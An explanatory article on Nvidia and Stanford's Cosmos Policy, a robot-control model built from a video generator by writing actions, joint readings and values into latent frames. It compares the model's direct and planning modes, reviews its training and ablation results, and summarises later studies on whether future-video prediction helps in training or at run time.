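# Cosmos Policy: Nvidia's video-based model for robot control and planning

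## What is Cosmos Policy?

Cosmos Policy is a robot-control model from the chip maker Nvidia and Stanford University. It takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints (proprioception) and a written task such as "fold shirt". It outputs the robot's next movements, a prediction of what the cameras and joint sensors will register after those movements, and a numerical estimate of how well the task will end. The researchers made it by fine-tuning (further training) Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with two billion parameters, on recordings of robots at work.

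*Cosmos Policy* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presented the model on 22 January 2026. Moo Jin Kim, the first of the paper's eleven authors, did the work during an internship at Nvidia. The project page by Kim and colleagues lists six authors under Nvidia alone, two under Stanford alone and three, including Kim, under both. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting. For developers, Joshi, Lin and colleagues wrote a blog post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Introducing NVIDIA Cosmos Policy for Advanced Robot Control*, and Kim, Dong and Gu wrote a step-by-step recipe, also titled *Cosmos Policy*.

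### Policies, world models and values

In robotics, a policy is a model that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Kim and colleagues define it using the Markov decision process, a standard formalism with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward and a time limit. For each state, the policy gives a probability distribution over actions. This works better than giving a single action because there is often more than one right move. If five candies lie on a table, a robot could reasonably reach for any of them, but averaging two good reaches would send it to the gap between two candies.

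Cosmos Policy starts with imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task to record a demonstration, which pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with the command the person gave. The network learns to produce similar commands in similar situations. For ALOHA, a real robot with two arms, Kim and colleagues used 185 demonstrations of four tasks, from 15 for folding a shirt to 80 for putting objects on a plate. Imitation avoids a long period of trial and error, but demonstrations show almost nothing except success, so a network trained only on them has little basis for predicting failure.

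The policy predicts a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. On ALOHA, a chunk has 50 steps and covers two seconds. Each step consists of 14 numbers, seven for each arm. Kim and colleagues predict movements in chunks because this makes motion smoother and raises success rates. The drawback is that the ALOHA robot carries out the whole chunk before the network receives a new image, so if a candy rolls away half a second in, the arm keeps going to where the candy was.

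Unlike a policy, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In Cosmos Policy, "state" is shorthand for what the sensors pick up. The model predicts only the joint readings and the images, although the true state of the scene also includes whatever the arms hide from the cameras.

The value of a state is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how well the task will end from there. Kim and colleagues give no reward until the final moment H, when the attempt gets a score R between 0 and 1. They label each earlier moment t of a recording with γᴴ⁻ᵗ × R, where γ is a discount factor, so that moments further from the end get a smaller share of the final score. With an illustrative γ of 0.99, a moment 100 steps before a complete success would get a label of about 0.37, and a moment 10 steps before it about 0.90. Every moment in a complete failure gets 0. The network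 learns from these labels to estimate the value of states it has not encountered before.

### How a video model generates by removing noise

The exact starting point was Cosmos-Predict2-2B-Video2World, which takes one image and a text description and generates the frames that follow. It is a diffusion model, and its training consists of repairing damage. The training program takes a clean video x₀, adds random noise n of strength σ, and gives the network D the damaged version together with the description c. Training then adjusts the network to make the squared error

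‖D(x₀ + n; σ, c) − x₀‖²

as small as possible on average, over many videos and many noise strengths. The opening image stays clean throughout, so the network learns to fill in the rest of the video around it.

To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise, at a strength of 80 on this model's scale, and the network estimates the clean video beneath it. The program uses the estimate to remove part of the noise, then passes the result through the network again. Each pass is called a denoising step. Because the starting noise is random, the same image and text can lead to different plausible videos. This is useful for a robot with several candies in reach, because different starting noise can produce a reach to the left or a reach to the right instead of an average of the two.

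The video model works on compressed video rather than pixels. A separate compressor shrinks the height and width of each image eightfold and, after the first frame, packs every four frames into one block of numbers, called a latent frame. Kim and colleagues also write the robot's actions, joint readings and value into latent frames, a technique they call latent frame injection. The video model then denoises actions the same way it denoises images.

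### Why start from video?

Many of the strongest robot policies are instead vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built from a model pretrained on still images paired with text. Kim was first author of the VLA OpenVLA and of a faster successor, OpenVLA-OFT. Kim's coauthors on the successor, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang, also coauthored *Cosmos Policy*.

A captioned photograph can teach a network what a ziploc bag looks like and what people call it, but it takes video to show how the bag gives way when someone pulls the slider. A model trained to predict the next frames of millions of videos has to learn something about how cloth folds and how a held object follows the hand. Kim and colleagues list what such models learn as "temporal causality, implicit physics, and motion patterns". Robot control requires this kind of knowledge, for example to choose where a gripper should be a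 fifth of a second from now.

They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that VLAs cope well with objects and concepts that don't appear in the robot data. A clean test would compare two policies that differ only in whether they were pretrained on video or captioned images. Comparisons between Cosmos Policy and existing VLAs don't isolate that difference, because the models also differ in size, design and training method, and some of the VLAs had already been trained on large collections of robot data. In August 2026, Nvidia made a broader version of the argument for world action models (WAMs), which are robot policies that learn to predict future observations together with actions. Nvidia says WAMs need fewer demonstrations than VLAs to adapt to a new robot, but it sells this technology, so the claim deserves independent testing.

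### Direct mode and planning mode

There are two ways to run Cosmos Policy, and much of the confusion about it comes from mixing them up.

In direct mode, the network produces one action chunk and the robot executes it. The same denoising steps also produce the predicted images, joint readings and value, which the software discards. For ALOHA, generating the chunk takes 0.95 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The robot pauses during that time, then moves for two seconds.

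In planning mode, the policy proposes several action chunks, eight in the ALOHA tests. For each chunk, the system predicts the state the robot would end up in, then estimates the value of that state. The robot executes the chunk with the highest value. Each decision takes about five seconds with eight H100s running in parallel. Planning also requires a second copy of the network, which Kim and colleagues trained further on rollouts, recordings of policies attempting the tasks and sometimes failing.

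The common summary of Cosmos Policy, that the robot predicts the future before it acts, fits only planning mode. Nvidia's forum announcement can give the impression that this is always the case by saying that a single model can "see, imagine, and decide", although the same post lists the two modes separately. In direct mode, the model generates the prediction alongside the action, and nothing checks the prediction before the arm moves. Nvidia's model card, *Cosmos-Policy-ALOHA-Predict2-2B*, describes the future images and values from the basic ALOHA model as primarily for visualization and interpretability. An engineer can save them to see where a chunk of actions is heading, but saving them doesn't change how the robot moves.

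Although Cosmos Policy is built on a video generator, it predicts only one future image per camera, showing the scene at the end of the action chunk. On ALOHA, that means three images of the scene two seconds ahead.

Prediction helps in direct mode too, mainly through training. Kim and colleagues found that a version trained to output only actions did much worse. Because the network denoises actions and images together, a partly denoised image may well also influence the action being generated with it. But in direct mode the model does not use a finished prediction to revise its actions.

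Cosmos Policy's headline success rates come from direct mode: 98.5% on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, which are both sets of simulated tasks. Kim and colleagues tested planning mode on only two tasks, both on the real ALOHA robot.

### Release and place in the Cosmos family

Nvidia launched its Cosmos platform at the CES trade show in January 2025 (The Robot Report, *NVIDIA unveils Omniverse upgrades, Cosmos foundation model, and more at CES*, 2025). The platform offers large models, which Nvidia calls world foundation models, that generate scenes of the physical world for people who build robots and self-driving cars. When it announced the first of these models, Nvidia described a policy that would simulate every possible path through a task and select the best. Cosmos Policy's planning mode is similar but works on a far smaller scale, with eight paths of two seconds each.

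Cosmos-Predict2 followed in June 2025, in sizes of 2 billion and 14 billion parameters according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Cosmos-Predict2*, and Kim and colleagues used the smaller one. Their paper appeared in January 2026, after Nvidia had promoted a newer model, Predict2.5, at CES earlier that month. Predict2.5 is a single model that can start from text, an image or a video, and it was trained on 200 million clips. The recipe by Kim, Dong and Gu therefore covers two versions of Cosmos Policy, one for each generation. They never trained the newer version for ALOHA because they had limited access to the robots, so all the results on real hardware come from the version built on Predict2. Nvidia has since released another generation, Cosmos 3.

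The code and trained weights of the original version came out on the same day as the paper. The weights come as four checkpoints, one each for LIBERO, RoboCasa and ALOHA, and a fourth that supplies the predictions and values for planning mode on ALOHA. Anyone can download them, but the model cards for the ALOHA checkpoint and for Nvidia's *Cosmos-Policy-LIBERO-Predict2-2B* specify a noncommercial licence and limit the models to research and development. A company that wants to build a product on them has to ask Nvidia for a separate licence. The newer version is in the repository of its base model, Nvidia's *Cosmos Predict2.5 2B*, which carries the NVIDIA Open Model License.

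The training data is less restricted. *ALOHA-Cosmos-Policy*, the set of 185 demonstrations on the real robot, has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that permits any use with attribution. Processed versions of the LIBERO and RoboCasa data can also be downloaded.

Running the model takes little computing power by current standards. According to Kim, Dong and Gu, direct mode needs one graphics processor with 6 to 9 gigabytes of memory, depending on the robot and its cameras. Planning mode can run on a single processor with 10 gigabytes if it evaluates the candidates one after another. Training takes much more computing power, with 48 hours on 8 H100 processors for ALOHA and 48 hours on 64 for LIBERO.

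Nvidia's forum post introduces Cosmos Policy as "A Unified Brain for Robot Control". "Unified" refers to the use of one network design for several jobs. Each checkpoint is made for one robot and one camera arrangement, and the ALOHA checkpoint works properly only with a controller that issues 25 commands a second. Nvidia warns that even small departures from its setup, such as in calibration or camera position, may significantly affect performance. It advises users to compare the commanded and actual joint positions on the first run, and to stop the robot if the gap is large.

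## How does a video model produce robot actions?

The video generator Cosmos-Predict2 has no input for joint readings, no output for motor commands and no way to take in a second camera view. Many earlier robot policies built on video models added a separate network to produce the actions. Kim and colleagues instead changed what the video model's frames contain and kept its layers the same.

### Inside the video generator

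Cosmos-Predict2 uses the compressor from Wan2.1, a video model that Alibaba's Wan team described in *Wan* (2025). The compressor turns a clip of 1 + T colour images, each H by W pixels, into 1 + T/4 latent frames, each a grid of H/8 by W/8 cells with 16 numbers (channels) per cell. The first image gets its own latent frame so that a user can start a video from a single picture.

The robot's camera images measure 224 by 224 pixels, so each latent frame has 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers. Four raw colour images contain 602,112 numbers in total, 48 times as many.

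A separate language model, Google's T5-XXL, converts the task description into 512 lists of numbers called embeddings. It has 4.8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the video network, but it doesn't have to run on the robot. A robot with a fixed set of tasks can look up embeddings computed in advance, as the example code in the developer recipe by Kim and colleagues does.

A diffusion transformer removes the noise. It has 28 blocks of layers and 1.96 billion parameters in total, according to *SmolWAM* (Owolabi, Olawore and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes Cosmos Policy in order to shrink it for small computers. The network divides each latent frame into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, or tokens, of 64 numbers each.

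The block design comes from the first Cosmos models, which Nvidia presented in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). Each block starts with self-attention, in which every token takes in information from all the other tokens in the clip. In cross-attention, the tokens then take in information from the text embeddings. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each block also uses adaptive layer normalization, which scales and shifts the tokens' values by amounts that depend on the noise level σ.

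Self-attention makes it possible to convert a video model to robot control. The model uses this mechanism to keep later frames consistent with earlier ones. If a later frame holds an action instead of a picture, the same mechanism can connect that action to what the camera shows.

In the training loss, ‖D(x₀ + n; σ, c) − x₀‖², D is this transformer, x₀ is the sequence of latent frames and c is the text embeddings. The noise n consists of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

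Nothing in this formula requires x₀ to be a picture. Any block of numbers with the right shape will do.

### Writing an action into a latent frame

Latent frame injection uses this freedom. In the version of Cosmos Policy for LIBERO, the simulated robot has one arm. According to Nvidia's model card, each action chunk in this version has 16 steps of seven numbers: six for moving and turning the hand, and one for the gripper. The software uses these 112 numbers to fill a latent frame of 12,544 numbers in five steps.

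1. It lines up the camera images in a clip and puts blank images, all zeros, wherever an action, a joint reading or a value should go.
2. The compressor converts the whole clip, blanks included, into latent frames.
3. The software rescales each of the seven kinds of number to run from −1 to +1, then flattens the 16 × 7 table into a single list of 112.
4. It repeats the list until the copies fill a frame. Since 12,544 ÷ 112 = 112, this takes 112 copies. (It is a coincidence that the list has 112 numbers as well.)
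5. It overwrites the blank's latent frame with the copies.

The training program then adds noise to this frame, and the network learns to remove the noise as it would from a picture. After training, the model generates a frame containing 112 slightly different copies of each number. The software averages the copies and converts the result back to the robot's units. It doesn't need to decompress the actions, because they were never compressed.

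Averaging the 112 copies should remove some random error. If their errors were independent, the average would be about ten times as accurate as a single copy. But one network produces all the copies in the same pass, so their errors probably have a lot in common and the gain is likely smaller.

The software treats joint readings and values the same way. A value of 0.90 becomes 0.80 on the scale from −1 to +1, and the software writes that number into the frame 12,544 times. On the two-armed ALOHA robot, a chunk has 50 × 14 = 700 numbers, so the frame has room for 17 full copies and most of an eighteenth.

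Although this is a crude way to store an action, the training errors indicate that the video model learns to handle it. After 40,000 training steps on LIBERO, Kim and colleagues measured an average error of 0.012 for actions and 0.007 for both future joint readings and values, on the scale from −1 to +1. Images had larger errors of 0.036 for the fixed camera and 0.068 for the wrist camera. Kim and colleagues infer that the network learns actions faster than images. The comparison is loose, though, because they did not rescale the image frames to the same range, and an image frame contains thousands of different numbers, while an action frame repeats the same 112.

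### The order of the frames

With three cameras, the full sequence has 11 latent frames. Kim and colleagues give this order for a robot with one camera on its wrist and two fixed cameras:

| Frame | Content | In direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank | Given |
| 2 | Current joint readings or hand position | Given |
| 3 | Current image, wrist camera | Given |
| 4 | Current image, first fixed camera | Given |
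| 5 | Current image, second fixed camera | Given |
| 6 | Action chunk | Generated |
| 7 | Future joint readings or hand position | Generated |
| 8 | Future image, wrist camera | Generated |
| 9 | Future image, first fixed camera | Generated |
| 10 | Future image, second fixed camera | Generated |
| 11 | Value of the future state | Generated |

The base model keeps only the first latent frame free of noise. In direct mode on the three-camera ALOHA robot, Cosmos Policy keeps the first five of eleven frames clean and generates the other six. The choice of clean frames varies during training, so the network also learns to predict the outcome of a given action and to judge a given outcome. Each camera accounts for two frames, so LIBERO, with two cameras, has nine frames, and a robot with one camera would need seven.

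The sequence starts with a blank because the compressor encodes the first image of a clip alone and all later images in groups of four. If the current wrist image came first, its latent frame would have a different structure from that of the predicted wrist image later in the sequence, even if the scene had not changed. Kim and colleagues put the blank first so that the compressor encodes every real image the same way.

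The compressor turns each group of four images into one latent frame, so if it received one image from each camera, it would combine several viewpoints in a single latent frame. To prevent this, the software puts four identical copies of each image into the clip, so that each latent frame shows one camera at one moment. The blank placeholders also come in groups of four. A two-camera clip therefore has 1 + 8 × 4 = 33 images, and a three-camera clip has 41.

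The trained network depends heavily on these details. Owolabi and colleagues removed individual frames from the LIBERO version without retraining it. Removing the frames for future joint readings and value raised the average action error from 0.009 to at most 0.019. Removing the current joint readings raised it to 0.058, and removing the blank first frame, which contains no information about the scene, raised it to 0.30. Encoding each camera image separately instead of as part of the 33-image clip raised the error from 0.0089 to 0.038. A small trained adapter reduced it to 0.0092, so the information was still present, but in a form the network had not learned to use.

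Owolabi and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in the text. A typical instruction is a few words long, so about 500 of the 512 embeddings are zeros used as padding. When they cut the list to 128 or 32 entries, the robot failed all five test episodes. In cross-attention, the weights over all the entries add up to one, and the padding normally absorbs much of that total. Without it, the real words get far more weight than in training. Correcting the arithmetic to restore the padding's share brought the robot back to five successes out of five.

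An engineer who wants to trim Cosmos Policy can't assume that an empty input is a useless one.

### Why the noise schedule had to change

For every training example, the program picks a noise level σ at random. In the base model, the natural logarithm of σ follows a bell curve with mean 1.39 and standard deviation 1.2. Half of all draws fall below about 4 and only about 3% exceed 40, but generation starts at 80.

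Since the actions lie between −1 and +1, noise of strength σ = 80 hides them almost completely. Owolabi and colleagues describe the same network on a different scale, where τ = σ/(1 + σ) is the share of noise in the mixture, which is 98.8% at σ = 80. The network's first estimate of the action therefore has to come almost entirely from the clean frames and the text, and the base model's schedule provides little training for this.

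Kim and colleagues found that the first estimates were poor and that the errors carried over into later denoising steps. They suggest that such errors matter less in video than in robot control. A slightly misplaced shadow does no harm in a video, but a gripper that closes a few millimetres from the slider of a ziploc bag misses it.

Their remedy was to draw σ from the original distribution 70% of the time and uniformly from the range 1 to 85 the other 30%. The share of training examples above noise level 40 becomes

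0.7 × 2.8% + 0.3 × (85 − 40)/(85 − 1) ≈ 18%,

about six times what it was. Kim and colleagues chose the 70/30 split to stay close to the original and did not tune it. They report better action accuracy and higher success rates from the change, but give no success rates with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Two outside studies of the finished model support the idea that the high-noise end matters most. In *MARS*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded what the network computes at each denoising step on LIBERO. The noisy input changed a great deal from step to step, but the network's output stayed close to that of the first step. Owolabi and colleagues found that a single pass at σ = 80, where the input is almost pure noise, was enough for the LIBERO tasks. The robot succeeded in 392 of 400 episodes, compared with 393 with the usual five steps. The one-episode difference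 is not meaningful, because they ran the five-step test on an earlier version of their evaluation software and the one-step version also used their image adapter.

Kim and colleagues also raised the noise level at which sampling stops. A standard sampler of this type continues down to σ = 0.002, but Cosmos Policy stops at σ = 4. On Owolabi and colleagues' scale, a sample at σ = 4 is still 80% noise, so the network never works on a nearly clean sample when it controls a robot. The network's last estimate of the clean frames becomes the output.

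Kim and colleagues found that stopping early lowered the error for actions, future states and values. They attribute this to a low signal-to-noise ratio at very small noise levels, but that seems backwards, because the ratio rises as noise falls. A better explanation may be that the model gets too little training at those levels. Under the new schedule, fewer than one training example in a thousand has a noise level below 0.1.

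The newer version of Cosmos Policy, built on Predict2.5, needed a similar adjustment. Its base model measures noise as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the developers used a setting called shift to skew the randomly drawn noise levels towards the noisy end. In their recipe, Kim and colleagues report that raising shift improved results up to a point and then made them worse, so they settled on a value of 5.

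### Does the architecture stay the same?

Kim and colleagues say they made "no architectural modifications" to the video model, and Nvidia's model cards repeat this. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026), a paper on compressing such models into smaller policies, refers instead to "minor architectural changes".

The claim of "no modifications" is literally true, because the transformer has the same blocks as before, with no added layers for actions and no separate module to decode them. But nearly everything around the blocks is different. The input contains images from several cameras and four frames of robot data, neighbouring frames no longer follow one another in time, and the noise schedule differs in both training and use. Fine-tuning also updated every weight in the network. "No new layers" would describe the method better, because "no modifications" can suggest that the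 video model works on robots with little or no adaptation.

Keeping the layers avoids adding a new action module, which would start with random weights and have to learn a representation of actions while the rest of the network learned to use it. Copying numbers into a frame is a fixed rule that works from the first training step.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Video Frames to Robot Meta-Frames*, observed this difference in their own robot policy, MetaWAM, which also starts from Cosmos-Predict2. The action error fell quickly in training when a fixed rule encoded the actions, but stayed high when small learned networks encoded them. They tried only one setup with learned encoders and say that such encoders may well work in others.

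Liang and colleagues mainly asked whether copying is a good rule. The video model was pretrained on latent frames from real scenes, and a frame filled with repeated numbers looks nothing like those. To measure the mismatch, they took Cosmos-Predict2 before any robot training, gave it frames of robot data with noise added, and recorded how far its restored version was from the clean frame, relative to the size of the clean frame.

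At noise level 1, the error was 0.65 for a copied action chunk and 0.59 when they encoded the same numbers as the strengths of smooth waves across the frame, a technique related to JPEG compression. The gap is modest, but it appeared at every noise level up to 5, and the wave encoding also did better in two models of the Wan family. They give no figure for an ordinary camera image, so the comparison shows which encoding fits the video model better, but not how badly the copied frames fit.

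Copying also wastes computation. The value is a single number, but it takes up 196 tokens, as many as a camera image, and the computation in self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. MetaWAM gives each robot signal its own group of channels, so the action chunk, the future joint readings and the value share one frame, and it moves the current joint readings into the blank first frame. This reduces the number of frames from 11 to 8 and the number of token pairs by 47%.

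| Encoding of robot data | Latent frames | Time per action chunk | RoboCasa success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in separate frames, as in Cosmos Policy | 11 | 0.479 s | 67.1% |
| Copies in one frame, divided into equal regions | 8 | 0.291 s | 65.9% |
| Copies in one frame, regions sized to the data | 8 | 0.291 s | 68.1% |
| Waves in one frame (MetaWAM) | 8 | 0.291 s | 68.9% |

The time saving is clear, but the gain in success over Cosmos Policy is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues trained MetaWAM with extra error terms for the robot signals, and their 67.1% for separate frames is identical to the figure Kim and colleagues published. On LIBERO, MetaWAM did slightly worse than Cosmos Policy, with 98.1% against 98.5%. The comparison among the three 8-frame versions is more informative, because they take the same time but differ in success by up to three points. This suggests that how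 the numbers are arranged in the frame affects the robot's performance, and that Kim and colleagues' layout works but had some room for improvement.

### One moment in, one moment out

For a robot with three cameras, the decompressed image frames show three views of the current scene, then the same three views at the end of the action chunk, with no images from the time in between.

On LIBERO, the predicted image is 16 steps ahead, or 0.8 seconds at the simulator's 20 steps a second. On RoboCasa, the network predicts a chunk of 32 steps, but the robot carries out only 16 before the network predicts a new chunk, so the predicted image shows a state the robot may never reach.

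The network also gets no history, only the current images and joint readings each time it runs. A single image can show where a candy is but not whether it is rolling. On ALOHA, the joint readings don't show motion either, because they consist of 14 joint angles without speeds. The network has no record of its previous attempt, so if a grasp fails and leaves the scene looking as it did before, only the random starting noise can make the next attempt different.

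Owolabi and colleagues tested the LIBERO version with shorter chunks, asking for a new one after 8 of the 16 steps so that the robot got fresh images more often. The robot failed all 60 screening episodes, with one denoising step and with five. They don't identify the cause, but they conclude that faster reactions would require changes to the training.

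## Why train one network to act, predict and judge?

Cosmos Policy uses the same weights to choose an action, predict its result and rate that result. The three functions differ in which latent frames the software supplies clean and which it fills with noise for the network to restore. Kim and colleagues trained all three in a single run and found that joint training helps even in direct mode, which uses neither the prediction nor the rating.

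It isn't obvious why learning to predict should help the network act. Training it to predict could teach it something about the scene that also helps it choose actions. Or the partly formed prediction could influence the action as the network generates both together. If the benefit comes only from training, a robot can skip the prediction at run time and react faster.

### Three functions from one sequence

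Write s for the current images and joint readings, a for the action chunk, s′ for the images and readings at the end of the chunk, and V(s′) for the value of that later state. A vertical bar means "given". Each training batch contains three kinds of example:

- Half of the examples train the policy, p(a, s′, V(s′) | s). The network gets the current state and has to restore the action, the later state and the value.
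- A quarter train the world model, p(s′, V(s′) | s, a). The network gets the current state and the action, and has to restore the later state and the value.
- A quarter train the value function, p(V(s′) | s, a, s′). The network gets everything except the value.

Suppose a recording shows the left arm picking up a candy. In a policy example, the network learns to generate both the reach and an image of the candy in the gripper. In a world-model example, it is given the reach and learns to predict only what follows. In a value example, it is given both the reach and the image, and learns to predict how well the task is going.

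The three distributions are connected by the chain rule of probability:

p(a, s′, V(s′) | s) = p(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(V(s′) | s, a, s′)

A network that had learned the policy's distribution perfectly would therefore have learned the other two as well, but a real network has to be trained on them too. The training program draws one noise level per example and applies it to every frame the network has to restore, so a policy example never pairs a clean action with a noisy future. Planning mode needs that pairing because it predicts what would happen after a particular action, and the world-model examples provide it.

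The frames follow the same order as the factors. In planning mode, the software generates the action first, then the future state, then the value, keeping the earlier frames free of noise at each step.

The training data also differs: policy examples come only from successful demonstrations, while world-model and value examples come from a larger pool that includes failures. In LIBERO and RoboCasa, 10 to 20% of the human demonstrations fail when the simulator replays them. The model can learn physics from a demonstration in which the robot drops a mug, but it shouldn't learn to imitate the drop. For ALOHA, the two pools are identical because the operators recorded no failures.

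### Where the value labels come from

The value labels are the discounted final scores, γᴴ⁻ᵗ × R, introduced earlier. Each training example uses the label for the state at the end of the action chunk, because that is the state the network has to evaluate.

Suppose a LIBERO recording ends in success at step 160 and a training example starts at step 100. The chunk covers 16 steps, so s′ is the state at step 116, 44 steps before the end. With an illustrative γ of 0.99, the label is 0.99⁴⁴ × 1 ≈ 0.64. If the attempt had failed, the label would be 0, however promising the state at step 116 looked. If the task gave partial credit and the robot had put three of five candies in the bowl, R would be 0.6 and the label about 0.39.

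This is the simplest way to make such labels, but every ALOHA demonstration succeeded, so R is always 1 and the label depends only on how many steps are left. The value in the basic ALOHA model is therefore something like a progress bar. It can tell an early stage of folding a shirt from a late one, but it was trained without any failures.

The labels also reflect outcomes under human control. A state from which a skilled operator nearly always completes the task gets a high value, even if the robot would fail from there on its own.

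### What the training costs

Kim and colleagues trained each version for 48 hours and varied the number of H100 processors.

| Version | Demonstrations | H100s | Processor-hours | Examples per batch | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | about 2,000 | 64 | 3,072 | 1,920 | 40,000 |
| RoboCasa | about 1,200 | 32 | 1,536 | 800 | 45,000 |
| ALOHA | 185 | 8 | 384 | 200 | 50,000 |

The LIBERO version goes through 76.8 million examples in training, and the ALOHA version goes through 10 million. The recipe by Kim and colleagues also gives commands for training on a single machine with eight processors, where several small batches are combined before each update to imitate a large one. At the same speed per processor, training on that machine would take about 16 days for LIBERO and about eight for RoboCasa.

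Only half of those examples train the network to act. If learning to predict and judge didn't improve the policy, half of the joint training would be wasted for anyone who only wants to use direct mode.

### Taking the parts out

Kim and colleagues retrained the RoboCasa version four times, removing one more part each time, to find out what each part contributes. All versions had the same training settings and computing budget, and each made 3,600 attempts at the 24 kitchen tasks.

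| Version | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full Cosmos Policy | 67.1% | |
| No value examples: half the batch trains the policy, half the world model | 66.6% | −0.5 |
| No world-model examples either: the whole batch trains the policy | 64.0% | −2.6 |
| The policy also stops learning to predict the value | 62.5% | −1.5 |
| The policy also stops learning to predict the future state | 44.4% | −18.1 |

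If the 3,600 attempts were independent, chance would shift each figure by about 0.8 points in either direction. The first drop, of half a point, is therefore too small to be evidence of a real effect, and the drop of 1.5 is doubtful. Value prediction seems to matter little in direct mode, which is unsurprising because it is meant for ranking candidates in planning mode.

The last drop is far too big to be luck. It happened even though the bottom three versions had twice as many action examples as the full model, because they used the whole batch for the policy. The version that learned only actions scored lower than all eleven earlier models that Kim and colleagues list for RoboCasa. The network therefore has to keep predicting images while it learns to act, because starting from a video generator is not enough by itself.

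Some of the 18-point drop may come from how the researchers removed the prediction. In a similar experiment on LIBERO, they masked the loss on the extra frames, so errors in those frames no longer counted. If they did the same on RoboCasa and left the frames in the sequence, the network would still have received the true future images during training, covered in noise. At low noise levels, it could have learned to infer the right action from those images. The true future images aren't available at run time, and a network that had never learned to restore those frames would fill them with meaningless content, then base its next denoising step on it. Testing a version without the future frames, or one whose action frames can't attend to them, would show whether this mismatch contributed to the drop.

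The LIBERO experiment showed a much smaller effect. The policy learned only actions and the world model only future states, while the value function trained as before. Success fell from 98.5% to 97.0%, which means twice as many failures. Most of the extra failures were on the long tasks, where success fell from 97.6% to 94.0%. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable here, because the LIBERO version still learned to predict images from the world-model examples that made up a quarter of each batch. LIBERO also tests the robot in conditions close to its training data, whereas every RoboCasa test uses objects the robot has not seen before. Prediction may matter more when the scene is less familiar.

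Kim and colleagues also tested what the video pretraining contributes, by training the same network from random weights for the same number of steps.

| Test | With video pretraining | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average success | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| ALOHA, shirt folding, score out of 100 | 99.5 | 80.8 |

The shirt score gives ten points for each of ten stages, such as grasping both sleeves, so 80.8 means the robot usually completed most of them. But it moved so jerkily that Kim and colleagues stopped testing this version for fear of damaging the arms, and they have no results for it on the other three real tasks.

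Pretraining on video helps a lot when there are only 15 demonstrations of shirt folding. But training both networks for the same number of steps favours the pretrained one, since a network that starts from random weights has more to learn and might catch up with longer training. The comparison is also with no pretraining at all, so it doesn't show whether pretraining on video works better than pretraining on captioned photographs.

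### Does the future help in training or at run time?

These experiments all change both training and run-time behaviour. A network that never learned to predict images also doesn't generate them alongside its actions when it controls the robot.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Fast-WAM* (March 2026), published two months after Cosmos Policy. Their model combines Wan2.2, a five-billion-parameter video transformer, with a one-billion-parameter action network that reads the transformer's internal activations. During training, the video transformer learns to restore future frames, but a mask stops the action network from attending to them. The actions therefore depend only on the current image, and the software leaves out the future frames at run time.

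They compared this with three variants built from the same components. The first denoises the future and the action together, as Cosmos Policy does. The second generates the future first and then works out the action from it. The third keeps the fast design but never trains on future video.

| Variant | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict, skips it at run time (Fast-WAM) | 97.6% | 91.8% |
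| Future and action together | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Future first, then action | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Never learns to predict | 93.5% | 83.8% |

RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two arms. On both benchmarks, skipping future prediction at run time changed the success rate by about one percentage point, while leaving it out of training lowered the rate by four to eight points. On a real robot folding towels, the variant trained without prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 810 for the variant that generates the future first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training.

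The joint variant and Fast-WAM have nearly the same averages, but their results differ widely on some tasks. On RoboTwin, the joint variant succeeded in opening a microwave in 3% of attempts in clean scenes, compared with 62% for Fast-WAM. It also did badly at pressing a stapler and putting a can in a basket. Across the other 47 tasks, it was ahead of Fast-WAM by about a point.

A more serious limitation is that the tests resembled the training data. RoboTwin has a setting with randomised scenes, but 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations also came from randomised scenes. The usual argument for building robot policies on video models is that such policies work better in unfamiliar situations, and this experiment hardly tested that claim.

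### What happens in unfamiliar conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues did test it, in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026). Using Fast-WAM's components and settings, they compared its fast design with the variant that denoises future and action together. The two differed only in whether the action part could attend to the future frames.

On standard LIBERO, the gap between the designs with and without future prediction was again about a point. Retraining both with 10 demonstrations per task instead of the usual 40 to 50 lowered the score of the design without future prediction by 8 points and that of the other by less than 1. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, instruction wording and other conditions, the gap was 14 points.

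The largest gap between the two designs came on tasks that the robot had never practised. For one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave the models only videos, without the actions. These videos raised the success rate from 6% to 70% for the design that predicts the future, but only from 2% to 6% for the design that doesn't.

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues found the same pattern on real robots in *iWAM* (November 2026). They trained on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of one type of robot arm in 564 scenes, and tested in places absent from the data. They compared a Fast-WAM design with one that generates the future first, using the same video model and the same size of action network for both. Each design attempted three tasks in simulation, 20 times per task under each of two settings, and three tasks on the real robot, 20 times each.

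| Test | Future at run time | No future at run time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.8% | 96.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.7% | 53.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| LIBERO, new tasks known only from video | 69.9% | 5.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of four kinds of change | 51.6% | 44.5% | Kapoor and colleagues |
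| DROID, simulated tasks in new places | 96.7% | 9.2% | Kapoor and colleagues |
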